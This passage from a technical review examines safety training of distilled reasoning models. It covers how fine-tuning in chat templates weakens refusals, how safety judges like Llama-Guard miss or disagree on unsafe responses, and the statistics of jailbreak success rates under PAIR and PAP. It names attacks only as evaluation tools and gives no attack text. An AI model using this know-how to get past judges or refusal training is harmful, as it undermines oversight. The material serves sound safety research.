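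The loss in reasoning accuracy depended on the student model. DeepSeek's 7B model kept its accuracy across the settings, but s1.1-3B got worse in all of them. Zhang, Loye and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models learned to reason from 800,000 examples and the s1.1 models from only 1,000. Reasoning skills learned from so few examples might be easier to disrupt. The two students also differ in size and origin, so this explanation is a guess.

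In the later version of the study, with XSTest prompts in place of the math problems, a learning rate of 0.000005 worked best. This is half the rate that Wang's and Jiang's groups used and the same as the rate for RealSafe-R1. The best rate also depends on the batch size and on whether training updates all parameters, so this value is not a general recommendation.

### Larger students and smaller gains

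Wang and colleagues trained five DeepSeek models on STAR-1 and found that the gain in safety shrank as the models got larger. The last column of the table shows what share of the original unsafe responses disappeared. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Student | Safety rate before | Safety rate after | Gain | Unsafe responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
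| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.5 | 85 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 47.9 | 88 |
| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 38.9 | 88 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 31.1 | 88 |
| 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 27.7 | 88 |

The gain fell by half between the smallest and the largest student, but STAR-1 removed nearly the same share of unsafe responses at every size. Larger students gained fewer points mainly because they gave fewer unsafe responses before training. Wang and colleagues similarly say that larger models already behave more safely. There is no sign in the figures that the data works less well on a large model.

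The improved instruction also worked about equally well across student models in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' experiments. It cut the average attack success rate by 89% to 94% in four students with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues found the reverse trend, with the smallest students improving least. In their re-run, STAR-1 removed 6% of the 1.5B student's harmful responses on StrongREJECT, 25% of the 7B student's and 93% of the 8B student's. Their own ThinkSafe data also did less for the smallest Qwen3 models. It lowered the safety average, which includes over-refusal and where lower is better, by 39% for the 0.6B model, 83% for the 14B model and 72% for the 32B model. Each ThinkSafe student writes its own training data, and weak models may write worse examples, which could explain part of the trend. STAR-1's data was the same at every size, so its reversed trend probably comes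 from the training or from differences between the base models.

The loss in reasoning performance had no consistent relationship with student size in Wang and colleagues' runs. The 7B student lost the most (3.0 points on average), the 1.5B, 8B and 14B students lost 1.1 to 1.4, and the 32B student gained 1.3. The 32B student's gain depends on HumanEval, where its score rose from 83.5% to 90.9%. Its score on the 30 AIME problems fell from 73.3% to 66.7%, a difference of two problems.

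### Chat templates and the loss of refusals

The format of the training examples can also affect safety. A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark where a turn begins and whether the user or the model is speaking. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the template affects a model's existing refusals. The students trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset and no safety data. The examples were either in the chat template or in a plain format with one label before the instruction and another before the response.

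The students were small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and each had a larger teacher from its own family. The training differed from the R1 recipes because the teachers did not write answers. Each student learned partly from Dolly's reference answers and partly from its teacher's probabilities for every next token:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

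The training loss has two terms, the ordinary SFT loss and the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Training lasted eight epochs and used rank-8 LoRA.

Whatever the training format, the main tests used the chat template. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response, first on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, and then on HarmBench, in percent:

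| Student | Before training | Trained in plain format | Trained in chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 26.7 / 12.2 | 27.4 / 29.8 | 30.9 / 39.8 |
| Gemma, 2B | 16.0 / 11.6 | 19.2 / 14.3 | 51.4 / 19.6 |
| Qwen, 3B | 36.3 / 17.7 | 34.9 / 17.8 | 41.0 / 30.8 |

All three students became less safe with the chat template, and Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench more than tripled. With the plain format, the changes were small except for Llama on HarmBench. That exception may not be reliable, because two other versions of the teacher loss left Llama at about 12.5% with the plain format, as did ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher.

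Students trained in the chat template also scored higher on usefulness, measured by how much their answers to ordinary instructions overlapped with reference answers. They averaged 29 to 30, compared with about 24 for the plain format. The plain format might therefore preserve refusals because students learn less from it, at least when measured in the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the Llama student trained in the plain format was both less useful and less safe on HarmBench than one fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher. But their argument depends on Llama's doubtful 29.8% figure.

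To look for a cause inside the models, they also calculated each student's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Training in the plain format barely changed this direction (cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical), while training in the chat template lowered the similarity to between 0.53 and 0.75. The larger change is consistent with a loss of refusals, but also with the student having changed more in every respect.

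Training in the plain format protects safety less than the main results suggest. When the researchers tested the models in the plain format instead, the students trained in it had also become less safe on SORRY-Bench. Gemma's rate rose from 19.9% before training to 41.0%, Llama's from 35.2% to 50.6% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. Students trained in the chat template also lost more safety on SORRY-Bench when tested in the plain format than when tested in the chat template. A company that runs the model itself can avoid this by always using the chat template, but anyone who downloads an open model can choose the format.

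### Separating the teacher's template from the student's

To find out which side's template caused the damage, Budathoki and colleagues gave teacher and student different formats. They ran this test with Llama and Gemma. The table again gives harmful-response rates on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, in percent:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 27.4 / 29.8 | 19.2 / 14.3 |
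| Plain | Chat | 26.4 / 11.4 | 16.9 / 12.5 |
| Chat | Plain | 28.3 / 13.4 | 18.3 / 12.8 |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9 / 39.8 | 51.4 / 19.6 |

They conclude that the student's template is the main cause, because using the chat template only for the student made both models slightly less safe than before training, raising their rates of unsafe responses by 1.2 to 2.3 points. When the teacher and student both used the chat template, Gemma's rate rose by 35.3 points on SORRY-Bench and Llama's rose by 27.6 on HarmBench.

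In the Gemma results, the damage comes from using the chat template for both the teacher and the student. Switching the student from the plain format to the chat template raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench by 34.5 points when the teacher used the chat template, but lowered it by 0.9 points when the teacher used the plain format. Switching the teacher to the chat template had nearly the same effect, raising the rate by 33.0 points when the student used the chat template and lowering it by 2.3 points when the student used the plain format.

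The combination is hard to explain because the damage occurs even without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly in the chat template raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench from 16.0% to 53.2%, and raised that of the larger Gemma model used as a teacher from 12.1% to 46.4%. When only the student used the chat template, half of its loss still came from this kind of fine-tuning, but its rate rose by only 2.3 points. The teacher's probabilities must have somehow counteracted the damage.

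A teacher reading a different format may give probabilities that conflict with the reference answers, so that the student learns little of anything. Usefulness scores for the mixed formats would help test this, but Budathoki and colleagues don't report them. If students trained with mixed formats were no more useful than before training, their intact refusals would be unsurprising. If they were as useful as the students trained entirely in the chat template, mixing the formats would be an easy way to protect refusals.

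Mixing formats across examples did not achieve this for Gemma. When half the examples used each format, Gemma's usefulness score was 29.6, close to the 30.2 it scored with the chat template alone, but its rate on SORRY-Bench was already 38.9%.

The results from ordinary fine-tuning are the most relevant to STAR-1 and the other R1 recipes, because those recipes train students on text, without using the teacher's probabilities. The interaction between the two templates matters more for on-policy methods such as OPSA, which compare the probabilities from two copies of a model.

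Safety data may need the chat template instead of the plain format. Training on Dolly's harmless requests can weaken a model's refusals, and the plain format limits that loss when people use the model in the chat template. If the plain format also limits what a student learns about refusing, safety examples should use the chat template that the deployed model will use. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained each student in its own chat template. Fine-tuning a student on STAR-1 separately in each format, then testing each version in both, would show whether the choice matters.

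## How safety is measured

A model's safety score depends on the test as well as the model. The clearest evidence comes from tests of DeepSeek's distilled models before any safety training. When two groups get different scores for the same weights, differences in training can't be the cause.

### Two scores for the same untrained model

Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested these models with Llama-Guard as the judge and greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. The table shows safety rates, in percent:

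| Untrained model | StrongREJECT: Jiang | StrongREJECT: Wang | WildJailbreak: Jiang | WildJailbreak: Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2 | 18.2 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| 7B | 36.4 | 36.1 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| 8B | 46.6 | 59.1 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| 14B | 42.8 | 68.4 | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| 32B | 50.5 | 74.1 | 57.2 | 58.4 |

The WildJailbreak differences are small enough to be chance, because each group drew its own random 250 prompts. StrongREJECT is a fixed set of about 310 requests, and greedy decoding leaves little random variation. The 25.6-point gap for the 14B model is about 80 requests, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

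A gap this large can change how effective a recipe looks. After training on STAR-1, the 14B model responded safely to every StrongREJECT request, which is a gain of 31.6 points from Wang's baseline and 57.2 points from Jiang's.

Other measurements don't consistently favor either group. For the 8B model, Lee and colleagues' figure of 46.0% is almost the same as Jiang's. For the 14B model, Jiang's 42.8% looks too low. When Jiang and colleagues sampled responses to 60 of the requests, the 14B model's safety rate was 58.0%. In Jiang's greedy test, the 14B model was also less safe than the 8B, whereas Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, fell steadily with size, from 0.36 at 8B to 0.30 at 14B and 0.25 at 32B.

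### What may have differed

The groups may have used different versions of Llama-Guard. Jiang's group cites the original 2023 paper and Wang's group cites the 2024 report on Llama 3, although a citation doesn't prove which version a group ran. A version that was stricter or more lenient overall should have changed the small models' scores too, but the two groups' scores for those models are within a point of each other. Different versions could explain the gap only if their ratings differ on a kind of response that mostly the larger models write.

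The prompt template could also explain the gap. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that chat templates and similar settings are not standardized and often go unreported. A template can force a model to start reasoning or let it skip the reasoning trace, which greatly affects safety. With an empty trace, the 14B model responded safely to 99.7% of StrongREJECT requests. If Wang's template had let it skip the trace on 45% of requests, that would account for the whole gap. This is a guess, since neither group reports how often the models skipped their reasoning.

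A limit on response length can also raise the safety rate. Jiang's group found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, so a low limit would cut off more of them, sometimes before the harmful part. The instructions for their published code don't state the token limit or the system prompt, which are set in a configuration file.

The fourth possibility is that one judge read the reasoning traces and the other read only the final answers. Jiang and colleagues had Llama-Guard label the two parts separately, for all of DeepSeek's models from 1.5B to R1 (in percent of responses):

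| | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace, safe answer | 41.1 | 49.0 |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Unsafe trace, unsafe answer | 34.8 | 36.5 |

Requiring the trace to be safe as well as the answer lowers the share of safe responses from 63.5% to 41.1% on StrongREJECT, but by only 8.1 points on WildJailbreak. The disagreement between the two groups is also large on StrongREJECT and small on WildJailbreak, so this difference in scoring is the best of the four explanations. It holds only if larger models recover from an unsafe trace more often than small ones do. That is plausible, but the published figures combine all model sizes, so they can't confirm it.

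Jiang's main scores probably cover the whole response, trace included, because the seven models averaged 47.9% on StrongREJECT with greedy decoding, well below the 63.5% for answers alone. Wang's group writes only that the judge labels "the response", which could mean the whole response or just the answer. Running one judge on the same saved responses, with and without the traces, would show how much including the traces changes the scores.

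If the judge does read traces, models that write none also have an advantage, because they have no trace that could be marked unsafe. This may explain some of the large improvement from forcing an empty trace and some of the high safety rate of students trained on GPT-3.5's short answers.

### When the filter is also the judge

In SafeChain, Llama-Guard selected the training answers and then scored the students. If it tends to miss one kind of harmful response, such as a refusal followed by a useful hint, those responses pass the filter, the student learns to write them, and Llama-Guard misses them again in the test.

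Let $s$ be the true share of safe responses and $m$ the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses. If the judge never flags a safe response by mistake, the measured safety rate is

$$\hat{s} = s + (1-s)\,m$$

Suppose a model starts with a true safe-response rate of $s=0.4$ and the judge misses a fraction $m=0.1$ of its unsafe responses, which gives a measured rate of 46%. Training raises $s$ to 0.6, but half of the remaining unsafe responses are now of the kind the judge misses. The measured rate rises to 80%, a gain of 34 points when the true gain is 20. A different judge that still missed only a tenth of the unsafe responses would measure 64%.

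The effect may be small. If Llama-Guard gave much higher scores to students trained on data it had approved, Lee and colleagues' switch to WildGuard as the filter should have lowered the students' scores more than it did. However, the two classifiers may miss many of the same responses, and the overlap may matter more when the teacher writes more unsafe answers. Zhang, Loye and colleagues reduce the problem by filtering with ReasoningShield and scoring attacks with Llama Guard 3.

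The same overlap can affect measurements of over-refusal. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to select training examples that fully comply with harmless requests, then used it again to judge whether the students complied with XSTest's harmless prompts. If GPT-4o mistakes some evasive answers for full compliance, it could make the same mistake both when selecting examples and when judging the students.

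### How reliable the judges are

In Jiang and colleagues' check against human labels, Llama-Guard had an error rate of about 12%. None of the models in that check had trained on SafeChain or a similar dataset, and Llama-Guard may make different mistakes on a student with a new way of refusing. Errors would do little harm to a comparison of recipes if they affected every student equally, but uneven errors could make one recipe look safer than another.

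*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled responses and found that they often did little better than chance when the attack, the tested model or the type of harm changed. Results under PAIR are therefore less certain than results on plainly worded requests. But a judge that guessed at random would give every student about the same score, so random guessing could not explain the drop from 54% to 12% that Zhang, Loye and colleagues measured after changing the generation prompt. A judge might still be scoring how a student refuses instead of how much harmful content it gives.

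*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that language models used as safety judges are not robust to superficial features of responses. Length had little effect on their judgments, which is reassuring for comparisons between long and short answers. Apologies could be more of a problem with distilled safety data, because the generation prompts for RealSafe-R1 and Improved CoT both ask for words like "sorry", and some students apologize before giving harmful instructions. A judge influenced by the apology would overrate the safety of these students.

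According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are also better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. StrongREJECT and AdvBench mostly test for explicit harm, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a student gives safe advice.

Agreement between judges can sound better than it is. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges agreed on 95.2% of responses when deciding whether a model had given harmful help. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

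$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both judges assigned labels at random, each at its usual rate. Kappa was 0.67, which implies that chance would have produced about 85% agreement. That happens when only about 8% of responses are unsafe, and each judge would then label unsafe only about 70% of the responses that the other did. Many safety-trained students also have attack success rates below 10%, so the choice of judge could change their scores by a large proportion even when the judges agree on almost every response. A human annotator agreed well with the main judge (kappa 0.86), but on a sample with extra unsafe responses, so the two kappa values aren't directly comparable.

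Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its labels. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave one judge three equivalent wordings of the criteria for classifying responses. The labels agreed with an average kappa of 0.747. This measures only consistency, because all three wordings could lead to the same errors.

In the o1-mini study, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same 3,150 responses from a Llama student. Claude labeled 1.9 percentage points more of them unsafe, a larger gap than the 1.4-point increase in Llama's unsafe rate after training in the main run. Gemma's 16.6-point increase is much too large for such a difference to explain. GPT-4o was also slightly stricter than the human raters, labeling 150 of 300 responses unsafe while they labeled 136. These are totals, so GPT-4o and the raters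 may have disagreed on more than 14 responses.

### Temperature and repeated attempts

Groups also differ in how they generate the responses that they score:

| Study | Safety judge | Decoding in safety tests | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (SafeChain) | Llama-Guard | Greedy for the trained students | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues (STAR-1) | Llama-Guard | Greedy | GPT-4o as judge; partial refusals count half |
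| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (RealSafe-R1) | Harmfulness score from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT | Temperature 0.6, averaged over several samples | 250 harmless prompts; full and partial refusals listed separately |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues (Improved CoT) | Llama Guard 3 | Greedy, up to 4,096 tokens | 150 harmless prompts; greedy, up to 2,048 tokens |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and a temperature of 0 is the same as greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues varied it for the untrained 7B and 8B models and found that both became less safe as the temperature rose. For the 7B model, the share of requests that got five safe responses out of five fell from 30% to less than 20% at a temperature of 1.2. Two other common sampling settings, top-p and top-k, made little difference.

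Part of that drop comes from how the score is calculated. At temperature 0, all five responses to a request are identical, so they are either all safe or all unsafe. At higher temperatures the responses differ, and one unsafe response is enough to fail the request, even if responses are equally safe on average. The 7B model's average safety rate was nearly the same with greedy decoding on the full StrongREJECT set (36.4%) as with sampling at temperature 0.6 on the 60-request version (35.3%). Switching from greedy decoding to moderate sampling therefore probably has little effect on this model's average, but it can greatly change a score that requires several safe responses in a row.

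The number of attempts matters in the same way for attacks. Zhang, Loye and colleagues allowed PAIR up to three attempts per question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 12% success rate against the 7B Improved CoT student would correspond to about 4.2% per attempt, and at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 57% of the time. The real figure for twenty attempts would probably be lower, because some questions are much harder to attack than others. Even so, a PAIR result means little without the number of attempts.

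### RealSafe-R1's two over-refusal rates

The largest disagreement about over-refusal concerns the released 7B RealSafe-R1 model. Its developers report that it fully refuses 88.8% of the harmless prompts that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues created for XSTest, while Zhang, Loye and colleagues report 36.0%. If the higher figure is right, the model refuses nearly everything that resembles a harmful request, so its low attack success rate would be unsurprising. The lower figure would mean that the model is overcautious but can still tell many harmless requests from harmful ones.

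Using a subset of the prompts can't explain the difference. A rate of 88.8% on 250 prompts is 222 refusals, which leaves 28 prompts without a full refusal. Even if all 28 were among the 150 that Zhang, Loye and colleagues used, the model would have refused the other 122, or 81%.

Partial refusals can't explain it either. The RealSafe-R1 paper puts them at 1.6% for this model, so the rate is 88.8% if they don't count, 89.6% if they count half, as in Wang and colleagues' scoring, and 90.4% if they count fully. The scoring rule matters more for the 1.5B RealSafe-R1 model, whose rate ranges from 72.0% to 81.6%.

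The two groups may define refusals differently. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also report lower refusal rates than Zhang, Zeng and colleagues for DeepSeek's untrained models, at 0.8% against 8.4% for the 7B model and 2.0% against 4.8% for the 32B. A scorer that recognized fewer refusals would explain these gaps. But the two groups' figures for the 32B RealSafe-R1 model are close, at 16.0% and 18.8%. A scorer that missed more than half of the 7B model's refusals should have missed many of the 32B model's too, unless the two models refuse in different ways.

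Differences in decoding could contribute to the gap if the 7B model is often about equally likely to refuse or comply. The 2,048-token limit could also cut off a long trace before a refusal, but refusals usually come early. A different template, or a difference between the released weights and those in the paper, would more naturally explain a gap in only one model. Neither paper gives enough detail to check this. Publishing the 7B model's responses with their labels would show whether the responses or the scoring differed.

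### 11 successful attacks against 22

Even if two groups used the same settings, a small test would leave uncertainty. In the comparison of GPT-4o and Claude as teachers, for example, 11 and 22 of 150 attacks succeeded, a difference of 7.3 percentage points.

If all 150 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0733\times0.9267}{150}+\frac{0.1467\times0.8533}{150}}\approx 0.036$$

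The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from 0.3 to 14.4 points. It barely excludes zero, and the true difference could be anywhere from tiny to very large.

The attempts are not independent, because the test uses 50 questions, each asked plainly and under two attacks. A question that gets a harmful answer in one form is more likely to get one in another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same question, the variance grows by a factor of

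$$1+(3-1)\rho$$

A correlation of $\rho=0.05$ is enough for the interval to include zero. With $\rho=0.2$, the interval widens to between −1.0 and 15.7 points. With $\rho=1$, all three results for a question would always be the same, so the test would effectively contain only 50 observations and the interval would run from −4.8 to 19.5 points.

This kind of clustering is a common problem. Standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item, according to a result from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) cited by *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. Here, three results per question can raise the standard error by at most a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7.

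Another feature of the test could narrow the interval. Both students faced the same 50 questions, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, some of the uncertainty cancels out. Let $d_i$ be the number of successful attacks on question $i$ against Claude's student minus the number against GPT-4o's. The best estimate of the standard error is then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{3\sqrt{50}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the 50 values. It handles both the clustering and the pairing, but it requires the results for each question, which the paper doesn't give. The interval would exclude zero if $s_d$ were below about 0.79.

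*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual formula, which relies on a normal approximation, is also unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, both for single models and for comparisons. If one of 50 PAP attacks succeeds, the formula gives an interval from −2% to 6%, although a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, another standard method, gives 0.4% to 10.5%. If none of the 50 succeeds, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, yet an attack with a true success rate of nearly 6% would still fail all 50 times in 5% of such tests. The zeros for STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 on plainly worded questions therefore don't show that the models never answer such questions.

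The gap between the two teachers seems more convincing on the 50 plainly worded questions alone (2 successes against 10). If the students were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. But correcting for the choice among three conditions raises that figure to about 8%.

Some other results from the same test are much more certain. Changing R1's generation prompt reduced the number of successful attacks on the 7B student from 57 to 10 out of 150. Even if results for the same question were perfectly correlated, the interval for that drop would be about 16 to 46 percentage points.

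### Training the same student again

These intervals account only for variation in the test questions and treat each student as fixed. Retraining a student with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the examples and produces a slightly different model. A recipe comparison should include that variation, because developers who adopt a recipe will train a new student.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues are among the few who measured it. They repeated their training on o1-mini's answers and scored every student on the same 3,150 prompts. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, in percent:

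| Student | Runs | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 18.8 | 21.6 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 0.33 |

If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. About 95% of such differences would be within 2.9 points for Llama, 3.0 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. On Llama or Gemma, a 2-point difference between two recipes, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

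For both Llama and Gemma, the main run had the highest unsafe rate of all the runs. This makes little difference to the conclusion for Gemma, because even its best run had an unsafe rate almost 14 points above the original model's. But it changes the conclusion for Llama, whose unsafe rate rose in the main run and fell in the other three.

How stable a recipe looks from run to run also depends on whether a paper reports safe or unsafe responses. Llama's share of safe responses ranged from 71.2% to 79.2%, a much wider range than its share of unsafe ones, because the number of unintelligible or irrelevant responses also changed between runs.

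Adding this variation, a standard deviation of 1.1 points for each student, widens the interval for the teacher comparison further. The interval then runs from −0.3 to 15.0 even if all 150 attempts are independent, and from −1.5 to 16.2 with a correlation of 0.2. The true variation could well be larger. The o1-mini students started as chat models and trained on about 28,000 answers, while the students in the teacher comparison were reasoning models that trained on 1,100 examples. With so few examples, a different random selection from the filtered pool could change the student as much as a new seed does.

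## Experiments that separate one choice from another

Repeated training runs and a large test can establish that one recipe makes a student safer than another, but not which part of the recipe is responsible. Finding that out depends on which versions the researchers train.

### Four designs and their cost

Suppose an old and a new recipe differ in five choices: the teacher, the generation prompt, the filter, the number of examples and the share of harmless ones. Researchers could compare the recipes in four ways, listed here from the weakest design to the strongest:

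| Design | Students to train for 5 choices | For $k$ choices | What it can attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two finished recipes | 2 | 2 | Only the total difference |
| Start with the old recipe and add one change after another | 6 | $k+1$ | The effect of each change in that particular order |
| Start with the new recipe and undo one change at a time | 6 | $k+1$ | The effect of each change when all the others are in place |
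| Train every combination (a full grid, or factorial design) | 32 | $2^k$ | The effect of each change in every setting, and all interactions |

Comparing finished recipes, such as STAR-1 and SafeChain, helps a developer choose which dataset to download, but it doesn't show the separate effects of the policies, the filter or the teacher.

Researchers who add changes one at a time can split the total effect into steps, but they test each change on a different starting recipe. If a strict prompt and a strict filter prevent the same bad answers, whichever one they add first gets most of the credit.

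The usual ablation tests every part the same way, by removing it from the full recipe. This suits a developer who wants to simplify a finished recipe, but it undervalues parts that can substitute for each other. For example, ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse left its filter almost nothing to remove from Qwen3-8B's answers. An ablation would make the filter look useless, even though the filter would have far more to remove without the instruction.

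A full grid avoids both problems, but with two options per choice, each additional choice doubles the number of students. Five choices would take 32 students, or 243 with three options each. Safety datasets are small enough that modest grids are still practical. At the 45 minutes per student that STAR-1 took on eight GPUs, 32 students would take one day and three runs of each would take three days, plus the time to write the data and test the students.

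### Two teachers and two prompts

Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained a small grid of this kind. They had R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write answers with the default prompt, which contains no safety instruction, and with the improved instruction. They then trained a copy of DeepSeek's 7B model on each of the four datasets. The table shows average attack success rates in percent, and the effects are in percentage points:

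| | R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Effect of switching to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 38.0 | 30.0 | −8.0 |
| Improved instruction | 6.7 | 14.7 | +8.0 |
| Effect of the instruction | −31.3 | −15.3 | |

Gemini was a better teacher than R1 with the default prompt but a worse one with the improved instruction. These differences cancel out, so the average effect of switching teachers is zero. The average effect of the instruction is −23.3 points, but it is 16 points stronger with R1 than with Gemini, and this difference is the interaction between teacher and prompt.

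With the default prompt, 12 fewer attacks succeeded against Gemini's student than against the other teacher's student, and PAP attacks accounted for 9 of the 12. With the improved instruction, 12 more succeeded against Gemini's student, and PAIR attacks accounted for 9 of those. The gap came mostly from a different type of attack under each prompt, so the reversal was not a single weakness moving from one student to the other.

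One possible explanation is that the researchers wrote the improved instruction after studying the risky patterns in R1's answers. An instruction written to prevent R1's mistakes may help less with a teacher that makes different ones. Researchers could test this by writing a second instruction based on Gemini's answers and giving both instructions to both teachers.

The choice of teacher had a much more consistent effect on over-refusal than on attacks. When Gemini replaced R1 as the teacher, the over-refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 8.0% with the default prompt and from 6.7% to 13.3% with the improved instruction. With the improved instruction, Gemini's student did worse on both attacks and over-refusal, even though the average effect on attacks alone might suggest that the choice of teacher makes no difference.

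Zhang, Loye and colleagues conclude that their findings hold across teachers. This is right about the direction of the instruction's effect, since the instruction lowered attack success with both teachers, but it is less true of the effect's size. The difference in effect between teachers (the interaction) is also uncertain. Assuming 150 independent attempts per student, its 95% interval would run from about 3 to 29 points. In a two-by-two grid, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so a test large enough to estimate the average effects can still be too small to estimate the interaction.

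The average of zero also depends on measuring the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, using Gemini instead of R1 reduced successful attacks by 21% with the default prompt but more than doubled them with the improved instruction, so averaging the ratios would favor R1.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a paper had reported only two of these students, the one with R1 and the default prompt (38.0%) and the one with Gemini and the improved instruction (14.7%). The total improvement is 23.3 points. Researchers who wanted to divide it between the two changes could train one student in between, but the answer would depend on which one they chose:

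| Order of changes | Credit to the teacher | Credit to the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher first (38.0 → 30.0 → 14.7) | −8.0 | −15.3 | −23.3 |
| Instruction first (38.0 → 6.7 → 14.7) | +8.0 | −31.3 | −23.3 |

Both calculations are correct for their own order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with the same problem in financial forecasting, recommends methods that don't depend on the order. One is the Shapley value (Shapley, 1953), which averages each change's contribution over all possible orders.

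Let $v(S)$ be the result when the changes in the set $S$ are in place. For $k$ changes, the Shapley value of change $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that does not contain $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in $S$ come before $i$. With two changes, there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

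$$\phi_{\text{teacher}}=\tfrac12(-8.0+8.0)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{instruction}}=\tfrac12(-31.3-15.3)=-23.3$$

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The values add up to the total; two changes that always contribute the same amount get the same value; a change that never contributes gets zero; and the value for a sum of two outcomes is the sum of the separate values. A change that does contribute can also get zero, as Gemini does even though it changed the result by 8 points in both settings.

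The Shapley values therefore hide that the better teacher depends on the prompt, and that the instruction works about twice as well with R1. A developer needs the four original rates, not the Shapley values, to identify the best recipe, which is R1 with the improved instruction.

Calculating exact Shapley values also requires the result for every combination of changes, so it doesn't reduce the number of runs. For two changes, Shapley values equal the ordinary averages from the grid. With three or more, the calculations differ because the grid average weights every setting of the other choices equally, while the Shapley value gives more weight to the settings in which none or all of the other changes are in place.

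Reporting the interaction separately avoids part of the problem. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems made of several components, measures how much of the variation in quality each component and each interaction explains. In the same kind of calculation for the four attack success rates above, the instruction explains about 89% of the variation, the interaction explains 11% and the teacher explains none.

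The order in which choices are added matters much less when they barely interact. The EOPSA experiment on Qwen3-1.7B also used a two-by-two grid, varying response length and token selection. Limiting the length raised the safety rate by 2.6 points on its own and by 2.0 points when added after token selection, so the Shapley values of 2.3 points for length and 5.4 for token selection are a fair summary.

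### Training half of the combinations

When a full grid would take too much compute, researchers can train a balanced subset of its combinations, called a fractional factorial design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to a small language model, including a different optimizer and an added gate in the attention layers. Sengupta trained two models for each of the 16 combinations that included one, three or all five changes. The experiment concerned pretraining rather than safety, but the design would suit the five pipeline choices equally well.

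Testing a change only on a baseline can mislead. Added alone to the plain model, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019, several times the normal variation between runs. Averaged across the 16 combinations, it raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the noise. Testing only on the plain model would have led researchers to recommend the gate for recipes in which it may do nothing.

Training half of the grid requires 16 fewer students but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. In a safety experiment with the same design, the interaction between teacher and prompt could not be separated from the three-way interaction of the filter, the number of examples and the harmless share. Repeating the runs reduces noise but does not separate the two interactions. Researchers have to either assume the three-way interaction is small or train more combinations.

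In Sengupta's experiment, the large gains were mostly additive. The one safety grid with two teachers gives less reason to expect additive effects, because the interaction is about two thirds as large as the instruction's average effect. With only five choices and small datasets, testing every combination seems worth the extra day of training.

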